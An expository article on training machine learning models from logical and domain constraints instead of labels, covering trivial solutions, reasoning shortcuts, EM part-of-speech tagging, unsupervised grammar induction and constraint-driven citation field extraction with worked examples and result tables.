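# Learning from logical and domain constraints in place of labels

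## What it means to learn from constraints instead of labels

Learning from constraints is a way of training a machine learning model on data without the correct outputs. A person instead writes down a *constraint*, a statement that correct outputs must satisfy. For example, a constraint might state that the heights of a thrown object trace a parabola, that a bibliographic entry has one title, or that three in ten messages are spam. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs satisfy the constraint, which anyone can check without knowing the correct outputs.

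The usual alternative, supervised learning, needs *labels*, which are the correct outputs for the training examples, supplied by a person or a trusted source. For a spam filter, each email in the training set is labeled "spam" or "not spam". Labels can be hard to obtain. Roth (2020), in *Incidental Supervision*, points out that an expert may need five minutes to write out the meaning of one sentence in a formal language, and that for some tasks annotation is impossible. Roth argues for *indirect supervision*, meaning any training signal that depends on the correct labels without stating them. Constraints are one source of it.

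People may also lack labels because they do not know the answers. Supervisors cannot grade the work of an AI system that outperforms them, but they may still be able to state conditions that a correct answer must meet, for instance that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. Such conditions provide less oversight if a model that gives wrong answers could meet them just as well.

### The two objectives

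In supervised learning the training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its label. The learner searches a class F of functions for the one whose outputs lie closest to the labels, where a loss ℓ measures the distance:

minimize over f in F: Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, replace this with an objective in which no y appears:

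minimize over f in F: Σᵢ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f)

The function g penalizes outputs that break a known rule. The regularizer R(f), which is also common in supervised learning, usually favors simpler functions. A single xᵢ can be a group of inputs, such as the frames of a video or the emails in a mailbox, so g can compare the outputs for those inputs.

A penalty of this sort makes the constraint *soft*, meaning that each violation adds to the loss, whereas a *hard* constraint rules out every output that violates it. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) separates methods that guarantee compliance from methods that put the rule into the loss. It covers the semantic loss, which is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that outputs drawn from the model's predictions satisfy the rule. For example, if the rule is "exactly one of these two emails is spam" and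 a model gives them spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. Predictions of 1 and 0 would bring the loss to zero, and so would predictions of 0 and 1, so the rule alone doesn't determine which email is spam.

Writing g and R is a form of supervision. Stewart and Ermon concede that it can take a lot of time, though the work does not grow with the size of the dataset. *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* (2018) points out that a constraint applies to every input, unlike a label, which applies only to its own. It adds that designing constraints takes strong domain expertise and that simple formulas may not capture complicated outputs.

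A more basic difficulty is that most rules people can write down are *necessary* but not *sufficient*, meaning that every correct output satisfies them but some incorrect outputs do too. For example, a filter that marks no email as spam never breaks the rule that every spam email contains a link. This is a *trivial solution*, one that satisfies the constraints while ignoring the input. The standard remedy is an *auxiliary term* in the training objective that excludes trivial or otherwise unwanted solutions. Stewart and Ermon, for instance, add terms that reward varied outputs when a constant output would otherwise satisfy the constraints.

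The *satisfying set* contains all the models, or all the labelings of the data, that meet the stated constraints. Constraints *identify* the right model when it is the only member of this set, up to a stated ambiguity such as scale or sign. If other members remain, the choice between them depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one member to another, including its architecture, regularizer, starting point and optimizer. Stewart and Ermon acknowledge that their method relies on this bias, and they hope that the wrong functions that minimize their objective will be "either nonexistent or too strange to converge to in practice".

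### Ten emails, three of them spam

Suppose ten emails arrive without labels, and a reliable source reports that exactly three are spam. Each email is either spam or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the ten, and 120 of them contain exactly three spam emails. The constraint rules out 88% of the possible labelings, but a labeling picked at random from the remaining 120 would correctly identify, on average, only 0.9 of the three spam emails.

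We can now restrict the model. Each email has a different score, say its number of exclamation marks, and the classifier must mark all emails on one side of a single threshold as spam. Only two labelings satisfy both requirements: the three emails with the highest scores are spam, or the three with the lowest are. Either a general fact (spam has more exclamation marks) or a label for the highest-scoring email is enough to determine which labeling is correct.

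| What the designer has fixed | Labelings that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 |
| Exactly three emails are spam | 120 |
| The classifier is a threshold on the score, in either direction | 20 |
| Exactly three are spam, and the classifier is a threshold | 2 |
| Both of these, and high scores mean spam | 1 |

The model class alone leaves 20 labelings, since the spam can be the top k or the bottom k emails for any k from 0 to 10, and the two directions give the same labeling when k is 0 or 10. Neither the count nor the threshold comes close to identifying the labeling by itself, so both are needed. More unlabeled data would not make up for a missing model class. With twenty emails, six of them spam, the count alone leaves 38,760 labelings, while adding the threshold classifier still leaves only two.

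A neural network flexible enough to memorize each email would be in the same position as the second row. It could reach any of the 120 labelings at zero penalty, and the result would depend on its inductive bias. Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues (2011), in *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, call a strong inductive bias "essential" for learning grammar from unannotated sentences, a problem with far more than 120 candidate answers.

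The assumptions have to be true as well as restrictive, because the one labeling they leave can still be wrong. If the true spam emails rank first, second and fifth by score, the last row of the table still contains one labeling, but it mislabels two emails.

The same counting appears in recent work on neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network that recognizes things to a set of explicit logical rules. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a network with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are that the first and fourth digits sum to 3 and that the second and third sum to 3. Of the 24 one-to-one assignments of digits to outputs, 8 obey both rules, and only one is the intended one. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two assignments,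 because the first and fourth can still trade places. (The paper gives four, which is the correct count if different outputs may share a digit.)

Takemura and colleagues attribute the surplus to symmetry, meaning that some rearrangement of the answers still satisfies every rule. They prove that if the constraints identify the assignment, no swap of two digits can turn one valid assignment into another. The converse is false, because a rearrangement that cycles three or more digits can satisfy every rule even when every swap of two digits breaks one. In the spam example, the symmetry is the reversal of the scores, which still satisfies the count of three.

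When a rule treats two concepts alike, a network can confuse them and still make correct predictions. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network can learn a "red light" detector that also fires for pedestrians and still stop whenever it should. The error shows up when the rules change, for instance if an emergency vehicle may run a red light but must not hit anyone. Researchers call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the trivial solution, in which the network meets the rules without learning any concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a system can avoid shortcuts depends on the rules, the coverage of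 the training data, the class of networks and the loss function.

### Single outputs, averages and relations

Some constraints apply to each output separately, such as the rule that a spam email must contain a link or that every sentence must have a verb. A program can check these one example at a time.

Other constraints restrict an average over a dataset. If a model outputs probabilities instead of definite labels, a designer can require its spam probabilities for ten emails to sum to 3. This is an *expectation constraint*, which restricts the average of some quantity under the model's predictions rather than each single output. It is weaker than requiring exactly three emails to be labeled spam. A model that gives every email a spam probability of 0.3 satisfies it without learning to distinguish spam from other email, so the constraint again allows a trivial solution.

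An expectation constraint can also apply within one example. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) require a part-of-speech tagger to find at least one verb per sentence on average, weighting each possible tagging by its probability. A tagger that gives probability one half to a tagging with two verbs, and one half to a tagging with none, meets the requirement. They accept this looseness to keep computation fast. Enforcing the rule on every tagging would require the model to track, at each word, whether a verb had occurred anywhere else in the sentence, but the fast algorithms for such models consider only neighboring tags. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) sets targets for the model's averages over a whole dataset and uses soft penalties, so the averages need only come close to the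 targets.

A third group of constraints relates outputs to each other. Two copies of the same email should get the same label, and the positions of a moving object in successive frames should fit one trajectory. The outputs can also come from different models. Roth describes a case where one model handles the verbs of a sentence, another handles the prepositions, and their predictions have to be coherent. Relations can be very informative, since a mistake on one output shows up as a conflict with others. But they tend to have symmetries, as when every label in a set of emails flips at once and the copies still agree.

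### Statistical tools for the later cases

The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data, as a function of the model's parameters. If each email is spam with probability r, the likelihood of one particular sequence of three spam and seven legitimate emails is r³(1 − r)⁷, which is largest at r = 0.3. Maximum likelihood training chooses that value. Many models also contain *latent variables*, which are quantities in the model that are not observed in the data, such as the part of speech of a word in untagged text. The likelihood is then the sum of the probabilities of the observed data together with each possible value of the latent variables.

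A *hidden Markov model* applies this to sequences. It assumes that a chain of hidden states produces the observations, that each state depends only on the state before it, and that each observation depends only on its own state. The textbook example in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, infers past weather from a diary of how many ice creams someone ate each day. With their parameters, the diary entry "3, 1, 3" together with the weather "hot, hot, cold" has probability

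0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0015

The first three factors give the chance of that weather, and the last three give the chance of those ice creams. Summing over all eight weather sequences gives a likelihood of about 0.029. In a tagger, words replace the ice creams and parts of speech replace the weather.

*Expectation maximization* (EM) is the usual way to fit a model with latent variables. It starts from a guess at the parameters, then alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each hidden value given the data, and the M-step re-estimates the parameters as though those probabilities were observed counts. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but EM can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest, which is one reason Jurafsky and Martin stress the choice of starting point. Even the highest maximum does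 not determine what the states mean, because swapping "hot" and "cold" throughout the ice-cream model leaves the likelihood unchanged. A worse problem, according to Ganchev and colleagues, is that the latent variables may explain common but irrelevant correlations in the data.

*Logistic regression* classifies each example separately. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how the model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b to get z, and converts z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It classifies an email as spam when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when z is above zero. With a single feature, this is the threshold classifier from the email example, and the sign of the weight determines which side of the threshold is spam, which the count of three left open.

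A *conditional random field* extends logistic regression to whole sequences. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, introduced it to relax the strong independence assumptions of hidden Markov models. It assigns the label sequence y, given the input x, the probability

p(y | x) = exp(Σₖ wₖFₖ(x, y)) / Z(x)

where each Fₖ measures some feature of the input and labels together, wₖ is its weight, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the model does not have to explain how the words arose, its features can overlap freely: a word's capital letter, its ending, the word after it. The most common version lets each feature look at neighboring labels only, which keeps the computation fast.

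The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. If the known spam rate is 30% and a model predicts 90%, the divergence is about 1.49 bits. Swapping the two rates gives 1.15 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric, as a distance would be. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains that the divergence is small when data drawn from p would be probable under q. Constraint learning uses it mainly as a penalty. Ganchev and colleagues take all the distributions over hidden labels that meet their expectation constraints, find the one with the smallest divergence from the model's predictions, and subtract that divergence from the log-likelihood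 during training.

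## Tagging and parsing raw text, where likelihood chose the wrong structure

A part-of-speech tagger marks each word of a text as a noun, a verb, an article and so on. Many words allow several tags ("trade" can be a noun or a verb), and the tagger must choose the right one from context. Researchers train hidden Markov models on untagged text with EM, hoping that a model that predicts the words well will also assign the right tags. In the early 1990s, researchers with enough hand-tagged text to check the results found that such models often did not assign the right tags.

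### Merialdo's million words

Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, used 42,186 sentences of hand-tagged Associated Press newswire, about one million words. Merialdo reduced the original tags to 76 and set aside 2,000 sentences (45,583 words) for testing. In the model, each tag depends on the two tags before it.

The probabilities can come from counting how often each word takes each tag and how often each tag follows each pair of tags in tagged sentences, or from running EM on untagged ones. Merialdo combined the two, first counting on some number of tagged sentences to get a starting point and then running ten iterations of EM on the words of all 40,186 training sentences. Each row of the table is one starting point, and the figures are the percentage of test words tagged correctly after a given number of iterations.

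| Tagged sentences counted first | Before EM | 1 iteration | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| 5,000 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| 10,000 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
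| 20,000 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| All | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

From a uniform start, EM raised accuracy from 77.0% to 86.6%, still below the 90.0% reached by counting tags in 100 sentences without EM. Starting from 100 tagged sentences, EM raised accuracy for three iterations and then slowly lowered it. Starting from all the tagged text, every iteration lowered accuracy, and errors on the test words rose from 1,365 to 2,183. Yet EM never lowers the likelihood of its training text, so the model's fit to the words was improving while its tags got worse.

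The first row starts as high as 77.0%, even with uniform probabilities, because a dictionary limits the tags that each word may take. Almost half the words in the text have only one possible tag and about a quarter have two, so even a random choice is often right. The dictionary is a hard constraint because the model gives zero probability to any word-tag pair that the dictionary omits, and EM can't raise a probability from zero.

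Merialdo built this dictionary by listing every tag that the annotators had given each word in the same million-word text, including the test sentences. It therefore always contains the right tag, and it leaves out tags that a word can take in English but never takes in this text. So the result in the first row still depends on a summary of a million labels, even though it used no tagged sentences for counting.

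### How a better likelihood can mean worse tags

The likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the tag sequences the dictionary allows, with no extra weight for the correct one. EM can raise the likelihood by shifting probability toward whichever tags help predict the words.

Suppose a corpus contains only the phrases "stock market" and "trade deal", equally often. All four words are nouns here, but the dictionary also allows each to be a verb. If a model tags every word as a noun, each word is one of four equally likely nouns, so each phrase has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If a second model tags the first word of each phrase as a verb and the second as a noun, each word is one of two equally likely options, so each phrase has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The second model makes each phrase four times as probable but gets half the words wrong. Its tags encode a word's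 position in the phrase, which is more useful for prediction than the part of speech.

Maximum likelihood training had worked well in speech recognition, where the hidden states describe how phonemes relate to the sound signal. Merialdo suggests it suits speech better than tagging because the correct match between phonemes and sound is hard to define precisely, while the relation between words and tags is much more exact.

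Merialdo also tried two constraints on EM, both starting from counts over all the tagged text. One fixed the tag probabilities of the 1,000 most frequent words, whose counts were already reliable. Accuracy then fell from 97.01% to 96.09% in ten iterations, compared with 95.21% for ordinary EM, so the constraint prevented about half of the added errors. The other fixed the overall share of each tag. Because this took more computation, Merialdo tested it only on a simpler model in which each tag depends on one previous tag. Accuracy fell from 96.87% to 95.30%, compared with 95.18% without the constraint, which prevented only 55 of 767 added errors. This weak effect is expected, because a model can have the right number of nouns and still tag the wrong words as nouns, just as knowing that three emails were spam in the earlier example did not determine which three.

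Merialdo advised checking accuracy on held-out tagged text after each iteration and stopping when it falls. This works, but it requires labels.

### Starting points

Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, tried to work out in advance when EM would help. ("Baum-Welch" is the name for EM applied to a hidden Markov model.) Elworthy trained taggers on hand-tagged text, damaged their probabilities in controlled ways and then ran EM on untagged text. Three patterns appeared:

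- **Classical:** accuracy generally rises from one iteration to the next.
- **Initial maximum:** accuracy is highest at the first iteration and falls afterward.
- **Early maximum:** accuracy rises for two to four iterations and then falls.

The classical pattern appeared whenever Elworthy replaced the word probabilities with the overall tag frequencies. An undamaged model showed an initial maximum when the untagged text was the same as the training text. With good word probabilities but uniform transitions between tags, or with text from a different source, the usual result was an early maximum. Elworthy thinks that EM was moving toward a model of similar quality in every case, which improved poor starting points and worsened good ones. Merialdo's table fits this account, since the five rows that start from 2,000 or more tagged sentences all end between 94.4% and 95.2%.

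On one of Elworthy's test texts, good starting values for either the transitions or the word probabilities were enough to beat the 89.22% accuracy from giving each word its most frequent tag. The undamaged model reached 95.96%, while a model that started with uniform transitions and uniform word probabilities reached only 75.49%. Restoring only the transitions raised accuracy to 92.96%, and restoring only the word probabilities raised it to 94.06%. Elworthy recorded the best accuracy within thirty iterations and counted only ambiguous words, which makes the figures lower than Merialdo's.

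Elworthy also looked for a way to predict a tagger's accuracy without tagged text. Neither the model's fit to the text nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial and new models predicted it well. Elworthy concluded that there may be no way to predict accuracy "without a source of information extrinsic to both model and corpus".

### Tagging without a dictionary

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, removed the dictionary. The model had 50 hidden states and learned from the words of the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of hand-annotated English. Johnson ran EM for 1,000 iterations from each of ten random starting points.

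Without a dictionary, nothing connects a hidden state to a particular tag, so Johnson matched states to tags afterward using the annotators' tags. 62% of the words were tagged correctly when several states could share a tag, and 40% when each tag could match only one state.

Johnson traced the gap to the sizes of the states. Six tags account for more than 55% of the words in the corpus, but EM spreads the words much more evenly over its states, so the nouns end up split among several of them. If several states can map to the noun tag, they all count as correct. Otherwise only one does. EM probably spreads the words evenly because one word can help predict the next only through the hidden state, which can carry the most information when all its values are about equally common.

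Two changes made the group sizes less even. A prior that favored states with few distinct words raised the one-to-one figure to 47%. Cutting the number of states from 50 to 25 raised it to 46%, but meant giving up on the rarer tags. Both changes lowered the score for shared tags, to 50% and 56% respectively, so they corrected the sizes of the groups more than their contents.

Johnson also cites Wang and Schuurmans, who improved a tagger that had a dictionary by keeping the tag frequencies at their true values. This is more encouraging than Merialdo's result with the same kind of constraint, but the true frequencies again come from tagged text. Banko and Moore, whom Johnson also cites, found that results with a dictionary depend strongly on how many tags it allows for each word. Results also depend on the starting point. Johnson's ten runs of EM ranged from 38% to 45%, and Goldberg, Adler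 and Elhadad (2008) mention the need for a good start in their title, *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*.

### Learning which words depend on which

Grammar induction tries to recover the structure of sentences, which leaves far more room for error than tagging. In a *dependency* analysis, every word except the main word of the sentence attaches to another word, its head. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", "payrolls" and "in" attach to "fell", "Factory" attaches to "payrolls", and "September" attaches to "in".

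*Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) describes how earlier attempts failed. One model learned links between words from 30 million words of newswire and did slightly worse than choosing a structure at random (39.7% of links correct, ignoring direction, against 41.7%). It linked words that tend to occur together, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not they were grammatically related, because these links helped predict the words and so raised the likelihood.

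Klein and Manning trained their model on the annotators' part-of-speech tags instead of the words. This removed most of the topical associations, but it also meant that the input was not raw text. They also let the model learn how many dependents a word takes, a property called valence. Earlier models could learn that nouns to the left of a verb attach to it, but not that a verb has only one subject.

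In this *dependency model with valence*, each head produces its dependents on the right one at a time, deciding before each whether to stop, and then does the same on the left. The probability of stopping depends on the head, the direction and whether the head already has a dependent on that side. The probability of "in September", for example, is the product of these factors:

- the probability that "in" does not stop before taking a first dependent on the right
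- the probability that this dependent is "September"
- the probability that "in" then stops on the right
- the probability that "in" stops on the left without taking a dependent
- the probability that "September" takes no dependents of its own

EM estimates all of these from expected counts, summed over every possible structure for each sentence.

The result depended heavily on where EM started. Klein and Manning blame random starting points for the very poor grammars in an earlier experiment by Carroll and Charniak. Klein and Manning instead started from a rough guess at the structures, in which every word takes the same number of dependents and is more likely to link to nearby words than to distant ones. They say this pointed the model in the "vague general direction" of real dependencies. The starting point biased the learner toward short links, which the likelihood itself did not do.

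On English sentences of up to ten words, the model found 43.2% of the links with the correct direction, compared with 33.6% for attaching words to their neighbors and 30.1% for random structures. Its most common disagreement with the annotation concerned noun phrases. The model made "the" the head of "the dog", while the annotation made "dog" the head. Many linguists defend the model's choice, and when Klein and Manning changed the grading to allow it, the score rose to 55.7%. So 12.5 points depended on a disputed convention, and a learner could hardly tell from the sentences alone which convention the graders had chosen.

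### Contrast and prototypes

Noah Smith and Jason Eisner proposed a different objective in 2005. Their *contrastive estimation* trains a model to make each observed sentence more probable than altered copies of it:

maximize Σᵢ log [ p(xᵢ) / Σ p(x′) ]

The inner sum runs over the sentence xᵢ and altered copies of it, such as those with two neighboring words swapped or one word missing. A copy with swapped words still contains both "congress" and "bill", so learning that these words share a topic helps the model little, while learning about word order helps it more. The constraint is the choice of copies, which reflects the belief that such changes usually damage a sentence's grammar.

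Contrastive estimation doesn't rule out every wrong answer. In the "stock market" example, the model that tags every word as a noun gives "market stock" the same probability as "stock market". The model with the wrong tags gives "market stock" a probability of zero, so contrastive estimation also selects the wrong tags. Johnson notes that Smith and Eisner also gave their tagger a dictionary.

*Prototype-driven learning*, which Aria Haghighi and Dan Klein introduced in 2006, starts with a few example words for each tag and extends the tags to other words that appear in similar contexts. These prototypes label a few dozen words of the vocabulary and determine which state stands for which tag. Without them, Haghighi and Klein's model got 41.3% of words right in one-to-one matching, according to Johnson. This was about the same as plain EM, so the model's many additional features did not make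 up for the missing prototypes. Later repairs to grammar induction constrained the grammar itself, for example by limiting how many kinds of dependency it could use.

### Neural grammars

Most recent work on grammar induction learns phrases instead of dependencies. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* builds a sentence from rules such as "A becomes B followed by C", each with a probability. A, B and C stand for types of phrase or word, and the learner has to work out which type each one represents. In a neural version, a network computes the rule probabilities from a vector for each symbol. Training usually maximizes the likelihood of the sentences, summed over all possible trees. Researchers score the trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that appear in the annotated tree with the share of annotated phrases that the parser found.

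*Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (Park and Kim, 2024) shows that two grammars can give every sentence the same probability and still prefer different trees. The proof covers grammars with a single class of words, T. In these grammars, the rules "A becomes B followed by T" and "A becomes T followed by B" produce the same strings, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of their probabilities. Moving probability from one rule to the other can turn left-branching trees into right-branching ones without changing the likelihood. Because of this symmetry, the likelihood can't determine the branching direction, just as the count in the spam example couldn't rule out reversed scores, which also gave three spam emails.

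Real grammars have many word classes, and for these Park and Kim rely on experiments. They trained one grammar from 32 random starting points and found almost no correlation between likelihood and F1, which averaged 57.4 with a standard deviation of 6.0. In another experiment, they steered training toward trees chosen in advance, using random trees for one grammar and trees from a good unsupervised parser for the other. The two grammars fit the text almost equally well, with negative log-likelihoods of 113.5 and 113.4 (lower is better), but their F1 scores were 34.9 and 65.3.

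*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the grammar with the higher likelihood produced worse parse trees. The paper's grammar reached an F1 of 64.6 on English, against 59.7 for an earlier neural grammar called SN-PCFG, but SN-PCFG had the higher average log-likelihood on the test sentences, −105.8 against −108.4. On Chinese, the two grammars had almost equal log-likelihoods but F1 scores of 51.8 and 40.6.

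Here the choice of structure depended heavily on the architecture. Yamaki and colleagues score each rule with an operation that treats parent and child symbols differently. When they replaced it with symmetric operations that had the same number of parameters, and still trained by likelihood, F1 fell to between 50 and 53.

The largest improvements have come from adding information to the likelihood. In *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to paraphrase each sentence. They rewarded trees whose phrases reappear in the paraphrases but are rare in the rest of the corpus, on the assumption that a real phrase carries a unit of meaning. This raised F1 by an average of 7.85 points across five kinds of grammar and four languages. They kept the likelihood in the objective because it stabilized training,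 and they found that it tracks accuracy well early in training, much as EM helped some taggers for a few iterations. The method uses no annotated trees, but it does rely on the language model's knowledge, which comes from far outside the corpus.

Park and Kim instead concentrate training on trees proposed by three other unsupervised parsers. When parsers with different biases agree on a structure, it is more likely to come from the data. Training this way raised F1 to 69.6 and cut the standard deviation to 0.6.

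Park and Kim (2025) found in *Probability Distribution Collapse* that many symbols in a neural grammar end up with nearly identical rules, so they redesigned the network to keep the symbols distinct. The redesigned grammar was more expressive, but when trained by likelihood alone it scored 46.2, compared with 52.3 for the standard version. When trees from other parsers guided its training, it scored 69.4, and 70.2 with more symbols.

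| Method | What guides training | F1 on English |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence branches to the right | Nothing | 39.5 |
| SN-PCFG, as rerun by Yamaki and colleagues | Likelihood | 59.7 |
| Yamaki and colleagues | Likelihood | 64.6 |
| Yamaki and colleagues | Likelihood and paraphrases | 68.1 |
| Park and Kim (2025) | Trees from three unsupervised parsers | 70.2 |
| Park and Kim (2025), smaller grammar | Annotated trees | 73.7 |

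These grammars split every phrase in two, but the annotated trees do not, so even a perfect binary parser could score only 84.3. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports a score of 95 for a parser trained on annotated trees, on a measure that also requires the correct name for each phrase. Accuracy is lower in most other languages. The grammar of Yamaki and colleagues, trained by likelihood, averages 46.4 over ten of them.

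## Extracting citation fields with rules and a few labels

A hidden Markov model can also split a citation into fields such as author, title and date by labeling each word with a field, just as a tagger labels each word with a part of speech. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, trained such a model on as few as five labeled citations and made up for the missing labels with eleven rules about how people write citations.

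Three of the rules concern the citation as a whole. Each field is one unbroken run of words and appears at most once, fields change only at punctuation marks, and the first field is the author or the editor. The other eight connect particular words or symbols to fields. For example, "pp." indicates page numbers, and four digits starting with 19 or 20 indicate a date.

The table shows one citation from the paper, with the correct fields beside those from a hidden Markov model trained on 30 labeled citations.

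| Field | Correct | Model without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lars Ole Andersen | Lars Ole Andersen. Program analysis and |
| Title | Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language | specialization for the |
| Editor | (none) | C |
| Book title | (none) | programming language |
| Technical report | PhD thesis | PhD thesis |
| Institution | DIKU, University of Copenhagen | DIKU, University of Copenhagen, May |
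| Date | May 1994 | 1994 |

In four places, the model changes fields between two ordinary words, such as "the" and "C". When Chang and colleagues added the rule that fields change only at punctuation, the model labeled the whole citation correctly with the same parameters.

### A learned score minus penalties

A *constrained conditional model* combines a score learned from data with penalties for broken rules. For a citation x and a labeling y, the total is

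score(x, y) = Σᵢ λᵢfᵢ(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖdₖ(x, y)

The first sum is the learned part, which in a hidden Markov model equals the logarithm of the joint probability of the words and labels. In the second sum, dₖ measures how badly the labeling breaks rule k, and ρₖ is the penalty for each violation. The model outputs the labeling with the highest total.

Chang and colleagues gave every citation rule the same penalty, −log 10⁻⁴. The penalty is subtracted from the labeling's log-probability, so each violation has the same effect as dividing the labeling's probability by 10,000. A labeling with one violation can be chosen only if the hidden Markov model assigns it more than 10,000 times the probability of every labeling with none. In their second task, finding fields such as rent and size in apartment advertisements, each violation divided the probability by only 10.

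Ideally, dₖ would be the smallest number of words that must be relabeled for the labeling to obey the rule. This is hard to compute, so Chang and colleagues go through the labels from left to right and count the words where a violation occurs. Suppose four words with no punctuation between them are labeled author, author, date, date. Two words need new labels, but the count is 1 because the field changes only once. Goldwasser, Srikumar and Roth (2012), in *Predicting Structures in NLP*, point out that counting lets the model penalize two bad changes of field more than one. With a yes-or-no measure, a labeling that had already broken a rule could break it again with no further penalty.

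### Training on the model's own labels

The rules can also improve the training data. *Constraint-driven learning* starts from a few labeled citations and a pool of 1,000 unlabeled ones, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train an initial model, λ₀, on the labeled citations, ignoring the rules.
2. Label every citation in the pool using the current model and the rules, and keep the K highest-scoring labelings of each.
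3. Train a new model on these labelings as though they were all correct.
4. Mix the two models: λ = γλ₀ + (1 − γ)λₙₑw, with γ = 0.1.
5. Return to step 2 with the mixed model and relabel the whole pool. Stop after five rounds.

Step 2 needs an approximate search because the rule that a title appears only once depends on the whole citation, not just on neighboring labels. Chang and colleagues use *beam search*, which labels the words from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial labelings after each word.

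They set K to 50 because a violation may have several equally good repairs. Suppose a sequence of 1s and 0s must have all its 1s first, and the model proposes 11101000. Changing one digit gives either 11111000 or 11100000. Training on only one of these could teach the model the wrong repair. In the experiments, keeping 50 labelings made little difference except with very few labels. With five labeled citations and rules at test time, it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 77.8%.

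The mixing in step 4 keeps the model from drifting too far from the real labels. Only step 2 uses the rules, so the training in step 3 is ordinary counting. The hidden Markov model can learn from the corrected labelings, but it still cannot represent a rule about the whole citation.

### Rules in training and rules at test time

Chang and colleagues tested on 100 labeled examples and averaged five runs, each with a different random set of labeled training examples. The table gives the percentage of words and punctuation marks labeled correctly. Every results column after the first includes self-labeling and mixing.

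| Labeled examples | Labels only | Self-labeling, no rules | Rules in training | Rules at test time | Rules in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 citations | 55.1 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| 20 citations | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| 300 citations | 86.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| 5 advertisements | 55.2 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| 20 advertisements | 68.1 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
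| 100 advertisements | 76.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |

Training with rules helped most when labels were scarce. For a citation model that already used the rules at test time, adding them in training gained 5.3 points with five labels, 2.1 with 20 and only 0.1 with 300. The gain from adding test-time rules to a model trained with rules shrank much less, from 6.8 points with five labels to 5.3 with 300.

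The hidden Markov model could not express the test-time rules, so more labels could not replace them. *Structured Prediction with Indirect Supervision* (Chang, 2011) showed this by training the model on 400 labeled citations, including the test citations. The model labeled 95.63% of the test words correctly, and adding the rules raised this to 99.22%.

With 20 labels and the rules used in both training and testing, accuracy on citations reached 86.1%, the same as with 300 labels and no rules. The other 280 labels still helped when the rules were available, since the model with 300 labels reached 92.5% when it used the rules at test time. The label counts exclude the development set on which Chang and colleagues tuned the penalty.

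Self-labeling without rules or mixing lowered accuracy when the initial model was good. With 300 labeled citations, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.7%, much as EM had made Merialdo's best taggers worse. Mixing in the initial model prevented this drop and raised accuracy to 87.1%.

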